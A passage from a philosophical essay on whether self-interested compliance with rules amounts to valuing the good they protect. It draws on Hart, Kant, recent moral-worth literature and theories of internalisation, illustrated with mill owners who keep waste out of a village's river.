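Uzan-Milofsky doubts that self-interested calculation can take people this far. She argues that most people will follow their own interest when it conflicts with mutual advantage, and that Gauthier gets a different result only because he builds impartiality into his idea of a fully rational person. According to Uzan-Milofsky, from 1993 onwards Gauthier no longer defended the details of *Morals by Agreement*, and he came to think that the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong place to start. He saw the problem instead as an assurance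 game, in which each person would rather cooperate with a partner than exploit her, as long as she can trust the partner to cooperate too. The players in that game already have something like the preference that MacIntosh thinks a constrained maximiser must acquire, but they lack trust.

Even an owner who values fairness for its own sake may not value the good her filter does for the village. The villagers downstream drink cleaner water because the two mill owners keep their agreement, but the owners made it to protect their boilers. If a pipe could carry both mills' waste past their intakes and release it just above the village, the owners could split its cost and switch off their filters while still being perfectly fair to each other. An owner who cares only about being fair to those who can be fair in return would have no reason to refuse the pipe, unless the villagers could do something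 for her.

### Accepting a rule

Law provides another example of acting from self-interest without calculating case by case. Nineteenth-century legal theorists, especially John Austin, treated laws as threats backed by sanctions. Oliver Wendell Holmes, an American judge, suggested viewing the law as a "bad man" would, who cares about it only to predict and avoid its penalties. The fearful owner is a bad man in this sense. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that such theories leave out everyone who takes "the internal point of view".

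Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, explains that Hart used the term for the attitude of accepting a rule. People who accept a rule intend to follow it, criticise those who break it using words such as "ought" and "wrong", and don't object when others make the same criticism. In a church where men are expected to bare their heads, a man who accepts the rule might say that it was wrong of him to keep his hat on last Sunday. A visitor can report that the congregation has such a rule without accepting it.

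Acceptance also differs from habit. Someone who often says "um" without knowing it won't reproach himself for saying it too seldom today. Acceptance differs from responding to a threat, too. The bad man thinks he is free to do as he likes whenever he can escape punishment, and he has no complaint against others who do the same.

Hart held that people can accept a rule without thinking it morally right. He said they may accept a legal system because of "calculations of long-term self-interest", concern for others, tradition, or merely a wish to do as others do. Shapiro gives the example of judges who apply the law simply to collect their pay. Hart did think that a system is most stable when people feel morally bound by it.

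A judge who works only for his salary is self-interested, as is the bad man who obeys only to avoid a penalty. But the bad man consults his interests each time he decides whether to obey, whereas the judge's interests explain why he took the job and stays in it. In court he asks what the law requires, and he may rarely think about his salary. Gauthier's constrained maximiser is similar, since she has self-interested reasons for her disposition but doesn't weigh up her gains again whenever she could cheat.

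A judge who secretly looks for safe chances to take a bribe is closer to Hume's knave, and it is doubtful whether he accepts the rule against bribery, even if he condemns bribery from the bench. Acceptance in Hart's sense requires an intention to follow the rule, and the knave intends to follow it only when it suits him. So lasting self-interest can support acceptance only if it leads a person to stop deciding case by case whether to follow the rule.

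### Accepting the rule without valuing the good

An inspector might enforce the law against dumping because she wants to keep her post and collect a pension. She tests the water conscientiously, tells owners who dump that they have done wrong, and would think it fair to be criticised for missing a test. She accepts the rule, but nothing in this attitude concerns the villagers' health.

Suppose the legislators misread a report, so the law forbids mills to release chalk, which does the villagers no harm, and does not restrict arsenic. The inspector measures chalk as carefully as she would have measured arsenic, and she sees no reason to do more. When sewage leaks into the village well, she leaves it alone because wells are not part of her job. She resembles a dutiful owner whose only principle is to obey the law, except that she accepts the rule for the sake of her pension.

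The village doctor, by contrast, values the good that the chalk law was supposed to serve but doesn't accept the law. He wants the villagers to be well, and he thinks the law is a waste of money. If an owner asked him, he would say to ignore it and spend the money on removing arsenic.

Hart even says that people may accept rules while realising, more or less vividly, that the rules are morally objectionable. An official could therefore accept a rule that serves no good at all, and then there would be no good for her to value.

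The inspector can be committed to a rule meant to protect the villagers' health without valuing their health, even indirectly. The lawmakers had that purpose, and she need not share it. She doesn't value the villagers' health as a means either, because her pension depends on her tests and not on how many villagers fall ill.

Hart thought that a legal system needs at least its officials to take the internal point of view, while ordinary citizens may all be bad men. If officials can accept the rules for the sake of their careers, a law could protect the villagers for many years without any inspector, judge or mill owner valuing their health for its own sake. The villagers might be content with this, but they would have more reason to worry if the law turned out to be about chalk, because nobody in the system would have a motive to notice.

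### When self-interest includes other people

So far, the self-interested person has been someone whose interests we can describe without mentioning anyone else's welfare. Gauthier begins with people like this because he wants to show that even they have reason to be moral. But real people's interests often involve other people's welfare.

The philosopher Neera Badhwar argues in *Altruism Versus Self-Interest* that the choice between the two is sometimes a false one. She opposes a view that she finds in philosophers from Kant, Mill and Sidgwick to Rawls, Nagel and Gauthier. On this view, concern for one's own interests can never be moral in itself, however farsighted, honest or courageous it may be, and helping other people is moral only if their interests are the motive. Whether self-interested conduct deserves moral credit is a separate question from what people value, but her claim bears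 on both.

A mother who nurses her sick son through the night wants him to get better for his sake, but her own life will also go badly if he dies. It would be strange to ask which she is really after, because his recovery is part of what she wants for herself rather than a way of getting something else. The same could be true of a benevolent owner who has lived beside the village all her life. If she says "I couldn't live with myself if I poisoned them", she is talking about her own interests, but it would be a mistake to group her with the employer.

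When an owner acts "in her own interest," it therefore matters what her interests include. If they include the villagers' welfare as an end, she can act out of self-interest and also value their health for its own sake.

However, this won't make the knave honest. The mother has a stake in her son's recovery because she already loves him, so that stake doesn't explain her love. An owner who isn't attached to the villagers has no such stake in their health. She may have excellent reasons to wish she were attached to them, perhaps because attached people are happier or have more friends. But those are reasons to change, and until she does, the villagers' illness harms her only by harming her mill.

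## Moral credit for doing right from self-interest

An owner who can't bring herself to care about the villagers may still keep her waste out of the river all her life because doing so is in her interest. She does what she ought to do, and the villagers have good reason to be glad, but few people would praise her. Philosophers who write about moral worth mostly agree that acting from purely selfish motives deserves no credit, but they disagree about why, and about which motives deserve it.

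### Kant's shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges all his customers the same fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant holds that the shopkeeper does what duty requires, but that his action has no moral worth because he does it out of self-interest rather than from duty.

Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, points out that the utilitarian John Stuart Mill held a view of motives similar to that of Kant's followers. Mill thought that a person's motive makes no difference to whether her action is right, but a great difference to what we should think of her. Arpaly imagines two people who give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other on her accountant's advice. Their gifts do equal good, but the compassionate donor deserves more praise.

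The usual argument against giving the shopkeeper credit relies on the idea of an accident:

1. A person earns moral credit for doing right only if it is no accident that she did right.
2. When someone acts only from self-interest, it is an accident that she does right.
3. So nobody earns moral credit for doing right only from self-interest.

In *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*, Singh notes that nearly everyone in the debate accepts some form of the first premise. If a man falls from a balcony and lands on you, you may save his life without deserving any praise. The second premise sounds odd because the shopkeeper sets his prices deliberately. In *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, Isserow (2019) explains it with the example of a woman who rescues a man only because he owes her money. Given her motive, it is an accident that she does what is right, even though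 it is no accident that she rescues him.

### What kind of accident?

Kant's wording suggests that the problem with self-interest is that it is unreliable. Without a moral motive, he says, the match between a person's actions and the moral law is "only very contingent and precarious", since other motives will sometimes lead her to do right and often lead her to do wrong. The self-interested shopkeeper, for example, might overcharge a traveller who will never come back.

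But self-interest can be reliable. If the government fitted every mill's pipe with a sensor that never fails and set a ruinous fine for any trace of poison, the fearful owner would never dump her waste. If "accident" meant unreliability, she would earn full credit for this because the government had bought better equipment.

Arpaly makes the same point by imagining a world in which an invisible hand makes the profit motive reliably produce right actions. She thinks there would still be something accidental about the shopkeeper's acting well. She compares him to someone who reads Nabokov's *Lolita* because he loves scandal. The novel is excellent, but not because it is scandalous, and that would be true even if the most scandalous novels were always the best. So an owner whose self-interest lasts for thirty years, as Gauthier's theory requires, doesn't earn credit simply because it lasts.

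Singh agrees that reliability is not the issue. He says the issue is whether the person deserves credit for doing right, which depends on how her motive relates to the rightness of her action. Even a good motive may lack the right relation. In his example, Dora goes to a concert because she believes the proceeds will go to charity. They won't, but she has promised a friend she would go and has forgotten the promise. Her motive reflects well on her, but she earns no credit for keeping her promise.

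Isserow thinks reliability isn't necessary for credit either. Some parents are so devoted to their children that they would wrongly refuse to let those children bear a tiny burden for the sake of many poorer children. We still praise such parents when they rightly make great sacrifices for their own children. Likewise, if a woman dives into dangerous rapids to save her poodle, it would be absurd to withhold praise because she wouldn't have jumped in for a heavier dog.

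It seems more relevant if she wouldn't have jumped in without an audience. Isserow's explanation is that this fact gives us evidence about her actual motive, which was to win applause. On Isserow's account, it is no accident that a person does right if she meets two conditions:

- She is moved by something morally relevant, and not merely as a means to something else.
- She acts competently, which requires justified beliefs about what she is doing.

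Cara, for instance, wants to do her duty but has no idea whether she ought to give to famine relief, so she tosses a coin. It happens to land on the right answer, but she earns no credit. Credit doesn't require certainty, though. A man who saves a drowning child may earn it even if he is only slightly more confident than not that he ought to risk his life.

The fearful owner may be very competent, but she isn't motivated by anything that makes poisoning the river wrong. So the second premise is true of her on Isserow's reading, however good the sensors are.

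This reading weakens the argument. On this reading, saying that the owner did right by accident means roughly that her motive had no suitable connection with what made her action right. Someone who thinks prudence deserves moral credit won't accept that premise. The comparison with *Lolita* is more persuasive than the word "accident", and it leaves room for another sort of credit. The employer who calculates what sick workers would cost her may deserve praise as a shrewd businesswoman, just as the novel's reader may be a good judge of scandal.

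The argument also doesn't apply to an owner whose own interests include the villagers' welfare for its own sake, because her motive is connected to what makes poisoning them wrong.

### Rightness or the reasons behind it

In 1981, Barbara Herman defended a version of Kant's view that moral worth requires acting from duty. She argued that people earn credit when they act from an interest in the rightness of their actions. She thought kindness alone isn't enough because it may lead people to help with the wrong things. In Isserow's version of her example, a kind passer-by hurries to help an artist struggling with a heavy painting outside a museum, but his kindness might just as easily have led him to help a thief.

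Arpaly and Julia Markovits hold instead that people earn credit by responding to right-making features, the facts that make an action right, even if they don't think of these facts as moral. One such fact is that the action spares someone from harm. The benevolent owner holds back her waste because it would make people ill, which is also why holding it back is right. The shopkeeper earns no credit because he charges fair prices for the sake of profit, and profit isn't what makes those prices right.

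On this view, the employer earns no more credit than the shopkeeper, even though she too is moved by the villagers' health. Isserow notes that Arpaly and Markovits require a person to be moved by such facts for their own sake. The employer cares about the villagers' health only because she cares about profit.

The best-known case in this debate is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes this is a kind of theft, and he blames his own weakness when he fails to turn Jim in. Since he thinks he is doing wrong, he can't be acting from duty. Arpaly thinks he may still deserve praise, depending on what moves him. If he is only squeamish, as Jonathan Bennett suggested, his action is a lucky accident. But Huck has spent many days talking with Jim and has even apologised to him, which was unthinkable for a white boy in his society. If Huck can't turn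 Jim in because he has come to see Jim as a person, he is responding to what makes helping Jim right.

Singh argues that neither wanting to do what is right nor caring about something that makes an act right is enough by itself for moral credit. In one of his examples, Simon helps a friend move house because it is right, but he thinks the right act is whatever benefits one's friends and harms one's enemies. A mill owner with the same belief would protect the villagers if they were her friends and poison them if they were her enemies. In another of Singh's examples, Anna tells a friend a painful truth because it is the truth. Telling the truth is right on balance, but Anna doesn't care about her friend's feelings and never considers whether they matter more.

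Singh concludes that a person deserves moral credit only if she acts on the moral reasons that make her action right, and does so because she takes them to be strong enough to make it right. Concern for doing right then guides how she responds to other reasons. This account fits a thoughtful person well but is harder to apply to someone who pulls a child out of the road without thinking. We might still say that she would have held back if she had seen a good reason to.

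In *Moral Worth: Having it Both Ways*, Isserow (2020) argues that a person can deserve moral credit for acting out of concern for someone or for acting because it is right, and that neither motive is superior. She invents a counterpart to Huck Finn called Schmuck Finn. Reading some moral philosophy has convinced Schmuck that slavery is wrong, but he still feels disdain for people of other races. He helps Jim escape only because he believes it is right. Isserow thinks Schmuck deserves credit because he asks himself whether he ought to act on his feelings, decides that he shouldn't, and overcomes them. She thinks Huck deserves credit because he acts out of concern for Jim.

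### Is it a fetish to care about rightness?

Isserow's view conflicts with a well-known objection from Michael Smith. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that good people care directly about things like honesty, justice and "the weal and woe of their children and friends". Someone who cares about these things only because they are right seems to care too much about morality and too little about people, which Smith called a fetish. In a related example from Bernard Williams, a man sees his wife and a stranger drowning, and saves his wife only after reflecting that it is permissible. She might reasonably have hoped that he would save her simply because she was his wife.

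Isserow replies that the objection relies on a poor picture of conscience as a set of rules to apply. She names this picture after Jiminy Cricket in *Pinocchio*. Someone who follows rules only because they are rules does make a fetish of morality. But a conscientious person also tries to find out what the rules ought to be and recognises that other people have claims on her.

The dutiful mill owner could have either kind of conscience. An owner whose only principle is to obey the law will release arsenic under the mistaken law that bans chalk but not arsenic, and feel she has done her duty. Smith's objection applies to her, and Isserow doesn't think such blind obedience deserves moral credit. But an owner with the better kind of conscience would ask what the law was for. Once she realised arsenic makes the villagers ill, she would stop releasing it even though the law allows it.

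The second owner could escape the objection without caring about the villagers, although a defender of Smith might say she escapes it only because she cares about them as well as about duty. Many conscientious people may care about both, but Isserow describes a woman, Meryl, who is going through a bad time in her marriage and is tempted to have an affair. She knows that it would devastate her husband, but she is too apathetic for that thought to move her. She stays faithful because she wants to do what is right. Similarly, the second owner might understand exactly why arsenic is bad for the villagers, feel nothing for them, and still filter it out because she thinks she must.

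She seems to deserve some credit for this. Unlike the fearful owner, she would keep filtering if the inspectors went away, because of a judgement based on the villagers' health. The villagers might still prefer an owner who was fond of them, but that preference is about whom to have as a neighbour and doesn't show that her action lacks moral worth.

### Two doctors who go golfing

Portmore, in *Moral Worth Requires a Fundamental Concern for What Ultimately Matters*, rejects both standard views. In his example, a patient will die unless two doctors, Slice and Patch, both operate on him that afternoon. Only Slice can do the cutting, and only Patch can do the stitching. If neither operates, the patient will die painlessly, but if only one does, he will die in agony. Both doctors want him dead. Each has promised to take her husband golfing and has decided to go whatever the other does.

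Since Patch won't come, Slice would only make things worse by going to the hospital, so she ought to keep her promise and play golf, and the same is true of Patch. Portmore adds that each doctor goes golfing out of concern to do what is obligatory, though this concern is weaker than her wish for the patient to die. On the view that acting from duty is enough for credit, both deserve it. In a second version, each doctor cares instead about whatever feature makes an action obligatory, so both also deserve credit on the view that concern for right-making features is enough.

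Neither doctor seems to deserve moral credit. Each did right only because the other was equally unwilling to operate. Portmore thinks they lack an appropriate concern for their patient. On his view, a person earns credit when her action is the correct response to valuing the things that ultimately matter, such as people, in the right way and to the right extent. He admits that Arpaly and Markovits may already hold something like this view, but says they don't make it clear.

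Portmore connects credit with valuing more closely than the other writers do. He thinks the dutiful owner earns credit only if her concern for duty comes from valuing the people her duty protects. His standard is demanding enough that he denies Huck credit if Huck would have helped Jim escape even knowing that Jim planned to kill several children. Isserow's example of devoted parents seems to count against this standard, since they deserve praise for what they do for their children even though they care too little about other people's children.

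A defender of the standard views could also question whether the doctors really act from duty. Each would have gone golfing anyway, because she wants her patient dead. Perhaps that wish prevents a concern for duty from earning the credit it otherwise would. To decide, we need to know how to judge actions done from several motives at once.

### Mixed motives

Fearnley (2022), in *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, describes a politician who volunteers at a food bank both to relieve suffering and to get publicity. Suppose either motive alone would have been enough. If we praise everyone who has at least one good motive, we may praise people who do right only because their motives happen to align. But if we praise only people whose motives are entirely good, we have to deny credit to someone who helps a friend move house both because she promised to and because she enjoys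 helping.

Fearnley therefore looks at what the politician would do in other circumstances. Suppose the newspapers call her a hypocrite because her own policies made people need the food bank. Her ambition now gives her a reason to stay away. If she would stay away in most such cases, her concern for the hungry is too weak to earn her credit, even though she helped this time.

The case of the burst tank that only its owner knows about is a test of the same kind, because fear of the fine and concern for the villagers no longer favour the same action. A less demanding test would remove the fine. But Fearnley thinks it is fair to ask what happens when the selfish motive favours a different action, since the person treats that motive as a reason in the actual case.

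This risks making credit too hard to earn, since hardly anyone would do right whatever the sacrifice. Fearnley answers that we should consider only normal circumstances, meaning those that are fairly common or that fit our norms about how things should go. It is normal, for example, for journalists to criticise politicians. A woman who runs a marathon for charity loses no credit if she would have stopped had she broken an ankle at the start, because such an injury isn't normal. A person earns credit only if she would do right for good reasons across a range of normal circumstances, and she earns more if that range is wider.

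The wider range matters because the strength of a motive can be misleading. Fearnley imagines two workers, Kirke and Lola, who each give a £500 bonus to charity. Kirke wants to help more than Lola does, but he also badly wants to keep the money and gives it away only after hours of struggle. Lola gives hers at once. If credit depended only on the strength of the wish to help, Kirke would deserve more, which seems unfair to Lola, who would lose credit for being less greedy.

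Chan (2025), in *The Moral Worth of Mixed Actions*, proposes that we weigh the total goodness of a person's motives against their total badness. How good or bad a motive is depends on what it is directed at and how strong it is. On this view, an action can earn credit even if some of its motives are bad, and even if the good ones wouldn't have been enough to produce it.

In another paper, *Acting Solely from Good Motives and the Problem of Indifference*, Chan adds that we should also consider whether a person cares about things in proportion to their importance. Suppose Kant's shopkeeper has two motives, duty and profit. Each is strong enough to make him charge fairly, but he acts on only one of them. To illustrate, Chan gives profit a value of 0 and duty a value of +10. The shopkeeper ought to care much more about duty than about profit, and since he doesn't, Chan subtracts 1 whichever motive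 he acts on. His action is worth 10 − 1 = +9 if he acts from duty and 0 − 1 = −1 if he acts for profit.

On this account, the fearful owner earns no credit, and her indifference to the villagers makes her action slightly bad, although it is still the right thing to do. Chan accepts this result and compares such people to Scrooge. But it seems more natural to say, as Aquinas would, that the fault lies in her lack of love rather than in her action. She is just as indifferent when she is asleep as when she is running her filter, so it is hard to see why we should count her indifference against her each time she obeys the law.

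### An owner moved by both the fine and the villagers

Suppose a mill owner cares about the villagers enough to spend up to 12,000 a year to protect their health. As before, the filter costs 20,000 a year and the fine is 100,000. In the first year, her chance of being caught is 30%. In the second, the government cuts inspections and the chance falls to 10%. In the third, it abolishes them. Each year, she adds the expected fine to the 12,000 she would spend for the villagers' sake, and runs the filter if the total is more than 20,000.

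| Year | Expected fine | What she would spend for the villagers | Total | What she does | Which motive would be enough alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30,000 | 12,000 | 42,000 | runs the filter | the fine |
| Second | 10,000 | 12,000 | 22,000 | runs the filter | neither |
| Third | 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 | stops | neither |

If a good motive has to be enough by itself, she earns no credit in any year. She probably earns none under Fearnley's test either. Governments often cut inspections, so years like the third are normal, and in them she would dump her waste. An owner who would spend 25,000 for the villagers would run the filter in all three years and could earn credit. One who would spend 40,000 would keep running it even if its price rose to 35,000, and she would earn more credit.

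Under Chan's 2025 proposal, even the first owner can earn some credit. Suppose her concern for the villagers is worth +4 and, as in Chan's other paper, self-interest is worth 0. If we ignore any deduction for caring too little, her action in the second year has a balance of +4. If she also wanted to humiliate a poorer rival who couldn't afford a filter, and that motive was worth −3, the balance would fall to +1.

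Chan's answer seems better for the second year. The fine gives the owner a reason worth only 10,000, so without her concern for the villagers she would have dumped her waste. It would be ungenerous to deny her all credit because of what she would do if inspections ended. The villagers also need to know how far they can rely on her, and they can use Fearnley's test to judge that.

The first year is harder, because the fine would have been enough without her concern. Whether her concern earns her credit for running the filter that year depends on whether it was one of the motives she acted on. If she acted only to avoid the fine, it earns her none, even though she cared just as much.

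### Credit for an action and valuing by a person

So someone can value a good and still sometimes act only from fear. Suppose the benevolent owner has paid for the village doctor for years. One Monday she is worrying about a quarrel with her bank and is about to put off changing a worn filter. She sees the inspector's boat, thinks of the fine and changes it. The villagers don't cross her mind. If a child fell ill that afternoon, she would be horrified, because she values the villagers' health for its own sake. But she gets no moral credit for changing the filter on any of the accounts, because she did it only to avoid the fine.

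A person who is usually selfish can also earn credit for a generous act. Fearnley imagines that Lola, who is usually rather selfish, gives away her bonus because of an uncharacteristic urge to help. She deserves as much credit as she would if she were always generous. Isserow thinks it important that people with serious moral faults can earn credit in this way, partly because recognising what they do well can help bring them back into the moral community.

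If Isserow is right about Schmuck Finn, a person can earn credit for protecting something he doesn't value for its own sake. Schmuck believes that Jim's freedom has value, but his prejudice keeps that belief from moving him. He helps Jim because he values doing right. Michael Smith defines valuing something as believing it valuable, so Schmuck may value Jim's freedom by that definition. He doesn't value it on Scheffler's account, because he lacks the feelings that account requires.

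Moral credit depends on why a person acted on a particular occasion, while valuing is a lasting disposition. Kant doubted that we can ever be certain of people's motives, even our own. But a villager who knew exactly why the owner changed her filter on Monday still wouldn't know whether she cared about his health.

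## How compliance becomes valuing, and how incentives can prevent it

People's motives can change while their conduct stays the same. An owner who first ran her filter because she feared the fine may find after ten years that she would run it even without the law, because she has come to care about the villagers. Aristotle and several religious teachers believed that conduct can cause this change. Psychologists have since tested whether threats and rewards help or hinder it.

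### Practice

In Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people become just by doing just things, as they become builders by building. He considers the objection that someone who does just things seems to be just already. He replies that a pupil can write a correct sentence by luck or because his teacher told him what to write, but he becomes a grammarian only when he writes from his own knowledge of grammar. Similarly, a just person has to know what she is doing, choose it for its own sake, and act from a settled character. A beginner can do the same things without choosing them for their own sake.

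Repetition alone doesn't explain how the beginner acquires this motive. Someone can lock the front door every night for years without coming to love doing it. Aristotle's explanation depends on pleasure: a man who abstains from bodily pleasures and enjoys abstaining is temperate, while one who resents it is self-indulgent. In "Aristotle on Learning to Be Good" (1980), Myles Burnyeat compares learning to enjoy virtuous action to learning to enjoy music or skiing. Nobody finds out what is good about skiing only by hearing about it, and on Burnyeat's reading the same is true of just actions.

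What people come to enjoy depends on what they notice while they practise. A plant owner who sees only a pipe and a pressure gauge may come to take pride in a well-run plant. She would probably have to meet some of the villagers, perhaps by testing the wells herself, to discover what is good about protecting them.

The medieval entry on fear translated by Dallas Medieval Texts applies the idea to servile fear, claiming that what a person first does only from fear of pain "by habit begins to happen by love of justice". The entry adds that this sometimes happens in well-disposed souls, and that servile fear first turns into a mixed kind called initial fear. So for years an owner may change her filter partly because of the fine and partly because of the villagers. But the entry doesn't explain why habit should produce love, and "well-disposed" may mean that some concern for justice was there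 from the start.

The Talmud expresses a similar hope about study and religious duties. In the tractate Pesachim, Rav Judah teaches in the name of Rav that people should always study the Torah and keep its commandments, even from other motives, because this leads to doing so for its own sake. According to a much harsher passage in Berakhot, someone who acts from other motives would have been better off never being born. Medieval commentators reconciled the two by distinguishing between ulterior motives. They held that a man who studies to be honoured may come to love study, and that the harsh passage is about a man who studies to vex other people.

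In the twelfth century, Maimonides described how studying for rewards might lead a pupil to value learning itself. A teacher gives a small child nuts or honey for reading. When the child no longer cares for sweets, the teacher offers fine shoes, then money, and finally the prospect of becoming a respected judge. Each reward keeps the pupil studying for a few more years, but it can only give him time to find something in the books that he likes better than the reward. In the end he may study for the sake of the truth, though Maimonides admitted that this last step is hard and that not everyone takes it.

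### Mill on money and virtue

In chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill describes how people can come to desire something for its own sake after first wanting it as a means, without anyone teaching them to. He holds that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, but admits that some people desire virtue for its own sake. To reconcile these claims, he compares virtue to money, which is worth only what it will buy, yet which many people want to have more than they want to spend. They first wanted money as a means to happiness, and through long association it has become part of what makes them happy. Mill thinks the same has happened with power and fame, and can happen with virtue. People first value virtue because it brings pleasure and protects them from pain, and later come to feel that it is good in itself.

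G. E. Moore objected in 1903 that Mill had erased the distinction between means and ends, and asked whether actual coins could be part of anybody's happiness. Mill could reply that having the coins, or knowing that one has them, is what makes a miser happy. A better objection is that someone who wants virtue as part of her own happiness may not want it for its own sake. Mill could use Bishop Butler's point about appetites to answer that being virtuous makes her happy because she already wants to be virtuous, so she doesn't want virtue merely as a means to happiness.

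Money is a worrying model for the mill owner, though, because the miser ends up loving the means and forgetting what it was for. An owner who has linked a clean inspection record with safety for twenty years might come to love the record in the same way. She would then value the record for its own sake, without valuing anybody's health for its own sake. Association can produce love of money or love of virtue, but Mill observes that the first often makes people harmful to others while the second makes them a blessing, which is why he wants society to encourage love of virtue.

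### Benefits that give the wrong kind of reason

Habit and association change people without their choosing the result. But an owner may also have self-interested reasons to want to care about the villagers, just as Gauthier's constrained maximiser has self-interested reasons to want to be fair. It is less clear that she can begin to care about the villagers for those reasons.

The difficulty comes from a wider debate about value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004), in *The Strike of the Demon*, discuss the view that a thing is valuable if it is fitting to have a favourable attitude towards it, such as desire or admiration. But people can have good reasons for an attitude that have nothing to do with the value of its object. In an example they quote from Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, you have a rich and generous but touchy friend, who will stop giving you things if he suspects that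 you envy his possessions. This is a good reason not to envy him, but it doesn't make his possessions any less enviable. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason.

Suppose the government pays 50,000 a year to every mill owner who cares about the villagers for their own sake, and can detect this without error. The fearful owner now has an excellent reason to want to care, but the payment has no bearing on whether the villagers' health is worth caring about. If she wanted them to be healthy because of the payment, she would value their health only as a means, and the government would detect that.

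Derek Parfit distinguished reasons that come from the object of an attitude from reasons that come from the benefits of having the attitude. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this distinction is of limited help. They prefer the idea that a reason of the right kind both justifies the attitude and appears within it as its ground. For example, the fact that illness makes the villagers suffer justifies the benevolent owner's concern and is also why she is concerned. The 50,000 can't be the ground of such concern. They think this proposal fails in some special cases, and they doubt that the problem has a general solution, but the proposal explains what is wrong in the case of the mill.

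The usual reply is that people can choose what to do, even though they can't simply choose what to care about. Blaise Pascal argued that it is prudent to bet on God's existence, and imagined a reader who answered that he couldn't make himself believe. Pascal told him to start as other believers had, by taking holy water and having masses said. Likewise, the owner could move to a house downstream, join the board of the village clinic and learn the children's names. The payment is a good reason to do all this. If she comes to care about the children, her concern will be based on what she has learned about them, and the payment will only explain why she went.

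She may still not come to care. She may merely endure the clinic's meetings. And if she keeps asking herself whether she cares enough yet to collect the money, she will be thinking about the money instead of the children.

### Choosing something to care about

Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, gives the fullest defence of the idea that people can rationally choose final ends. Social scientists often assume that people can rationally choose only the means to their ultimate aims, not the aims themselves. Besides final and instrumental ends, Schmidtz recognises a third familiar kind, the constitutive end. If someone wants aerobic exercise, running two miles is a constitutive end because it is itself a way of getting exercise.

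Schmidtz then adds a fourth kind of end, which he calls maieutic, after the Greek word for midwifery. People achieve a maieutic end by coming to have other ends. In his example, a teenager called Kate badly wants a career but has no idea what to do with her life. Her wish for a career is a maieutic end. It leads her to settle on medicine, and she later pursues surgery for its own sake.

Schmidtz argues that a person's reasons for choosing an end can differ from her reasons for pursuing it afterwards. This is his answer to the objection that if Kate chose medicine in order to have a career, she must be pursuing it as a means to having one. He may have encouraged his own taste for writing because it would help him get a university post, but he could still want to write after he retired. Whether the two reasons differ in a given case is a question about human psychology.

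The two relations also differ in what happens when the earlier aim ends. If Kate wants to be a surgeon only for the prestige, she has no reason to continue once she stops caring about prestige. But her teenage aim of settling on a career ended because she achieved it, and that doesn't make surgery pointless. She may still value having a career. Schmidtz compares this to a parked car, which its owner always values but has to chase only if the brake fails.

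Suppose a mill owner retires and finds her days empty. She starts raising money for the village clinic, which she picks over the opera house because it is nearer. At first, she needs something to do, and the patients are almost incidental. Five years later, she argues with ministers on the patients' behalf even though her days are now too full. If someone offered her an equally absorbing post at the opera house and she left without another thought for the patients, we would conclude that she had only been keeping busy. Schmidtz accepts that some people pursue their careers only to keep busy.

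However, Schmidtz defines ends as things people actually pursue, and pursuing a thing isn't the same as valuing it. The retired owner could work for the clinic with no further purpose and still lack the feelings that Scheffler thinks valuing requires. Schmidtz thinks that adopting an end often changes a person's attitude towards it. He also allows that someone can choose an end partly because she expects to find reasons for pursuing it later. For example, a student might major in philosophy because she expects to come to see it as good in itself. That fits well with Pascal's advice, since the student may continue with philosophy for different reasons from the ones that led her to choose it.

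Fear of a fine doesn't naturally lead to valuing by this route. Kate and the retired owner both wanted something to care about, and they satisfied that want by coming to care. The fearful owner wants to keep her money, which she can do without caring about anyone.

### Stages of internalisation

Psychologists call it internalisation when people come to follow as their own a rule they first followed for outside reasons. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory distinguishes four ways of being motivated by something other than enjoyment of the activity. In external regulation, a person acts to get a reward or avoid a penalty. In introjection, she pressures herself, acting to avoid guilt and shame or to feel proud. In identification, she accepts the purpose of the activity as personally important. In integration, she has also reconciled that purpose with her other values. According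 to the theory, people don't have to pass through all four in order.

| Type of motivation | Why the owner runs her filter | Does this involve valuing the villagers' health for its own sake? |
|---|---|---|
| External regulation | She would have to pay a fine | No |
| Introjection | She would feel like a bad person if she didn't | Not if she only wants to escape the feeling |
| Identification | She thinks the purpose of the rule is important | Yes, if that purpose is their health and she doesn't want it merely for profit |
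| Integration | The purpose also fits with the rest of what she values | Yes, on the same condition |

Introjection resembles Watson's case of a man who shrinks from divorce because of his upbringing. But guilt can also come from concern. An owner who feels guilty because she made a child ill differs from one who feels guilty whenever she breaks any rule, though both might give the same answer on a questionnaire. Identification also needs careful interpretation, because the employer could sincerely call clean water very important to her.

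The theory's terms can be misleading. Deci and Ryan call motivation intrinsic when people act because they find the activity interesting or enjoyable, and they call even integration extrinsic, because the person acts for the sake of a result. So an owner who values the villagers' health for its own sake but finds filters tedious is extrinsically motivated to clean hers. An owner who loves tinkering with filters is intrinsically motivated, even if she doesn't care about the villagers at all.

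Ellett and Ericson (2002), in *Misleading the Students*, criticize Anita Woolfolk's widely used educational psychology textbook for a similar confusion. They say it leads students to mix up intrinsic motivation with intrinsic value by describing enjoyable activities as their own reward. When the philosopher R. S. Peters wrote that an educated person sees knowledge as valuable in itself, he didn't mean that she enjoys it. Ellett and Ericson also reject the textbook's contrast between free choice and the influence of others. A courageous person probably became courageous largely through other people's influence, and they think such influence can enable her to act rather than constrain her. By the same reasoning, an owner's concern for the villagers can be fully her own even if a stern inspector first made her think about them.

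How someone imposes a rule seems to affect how far people internalise it. In an experiment published in 1994, Deci and colleagues had people do a dull task, pressing a key whenever a light appeared on a screen. The experimenters varied whether they explained why the task was useful, admitted that it was boring, and spoke in a way that left people some choice. People who had more of these supports did more of the task when they were free to stop. Their behaviour also matched how they said they felt about the task, while those with fewer supports who carried on seemed to do so from inner pressure. This suggests that an inspector who explains what the waste does to the wells may achieve more than one who only quotes the fine. But nobody's health depended on the task in the experiment, so the result may not apply to the inspector's case.

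### Mild and severe threats

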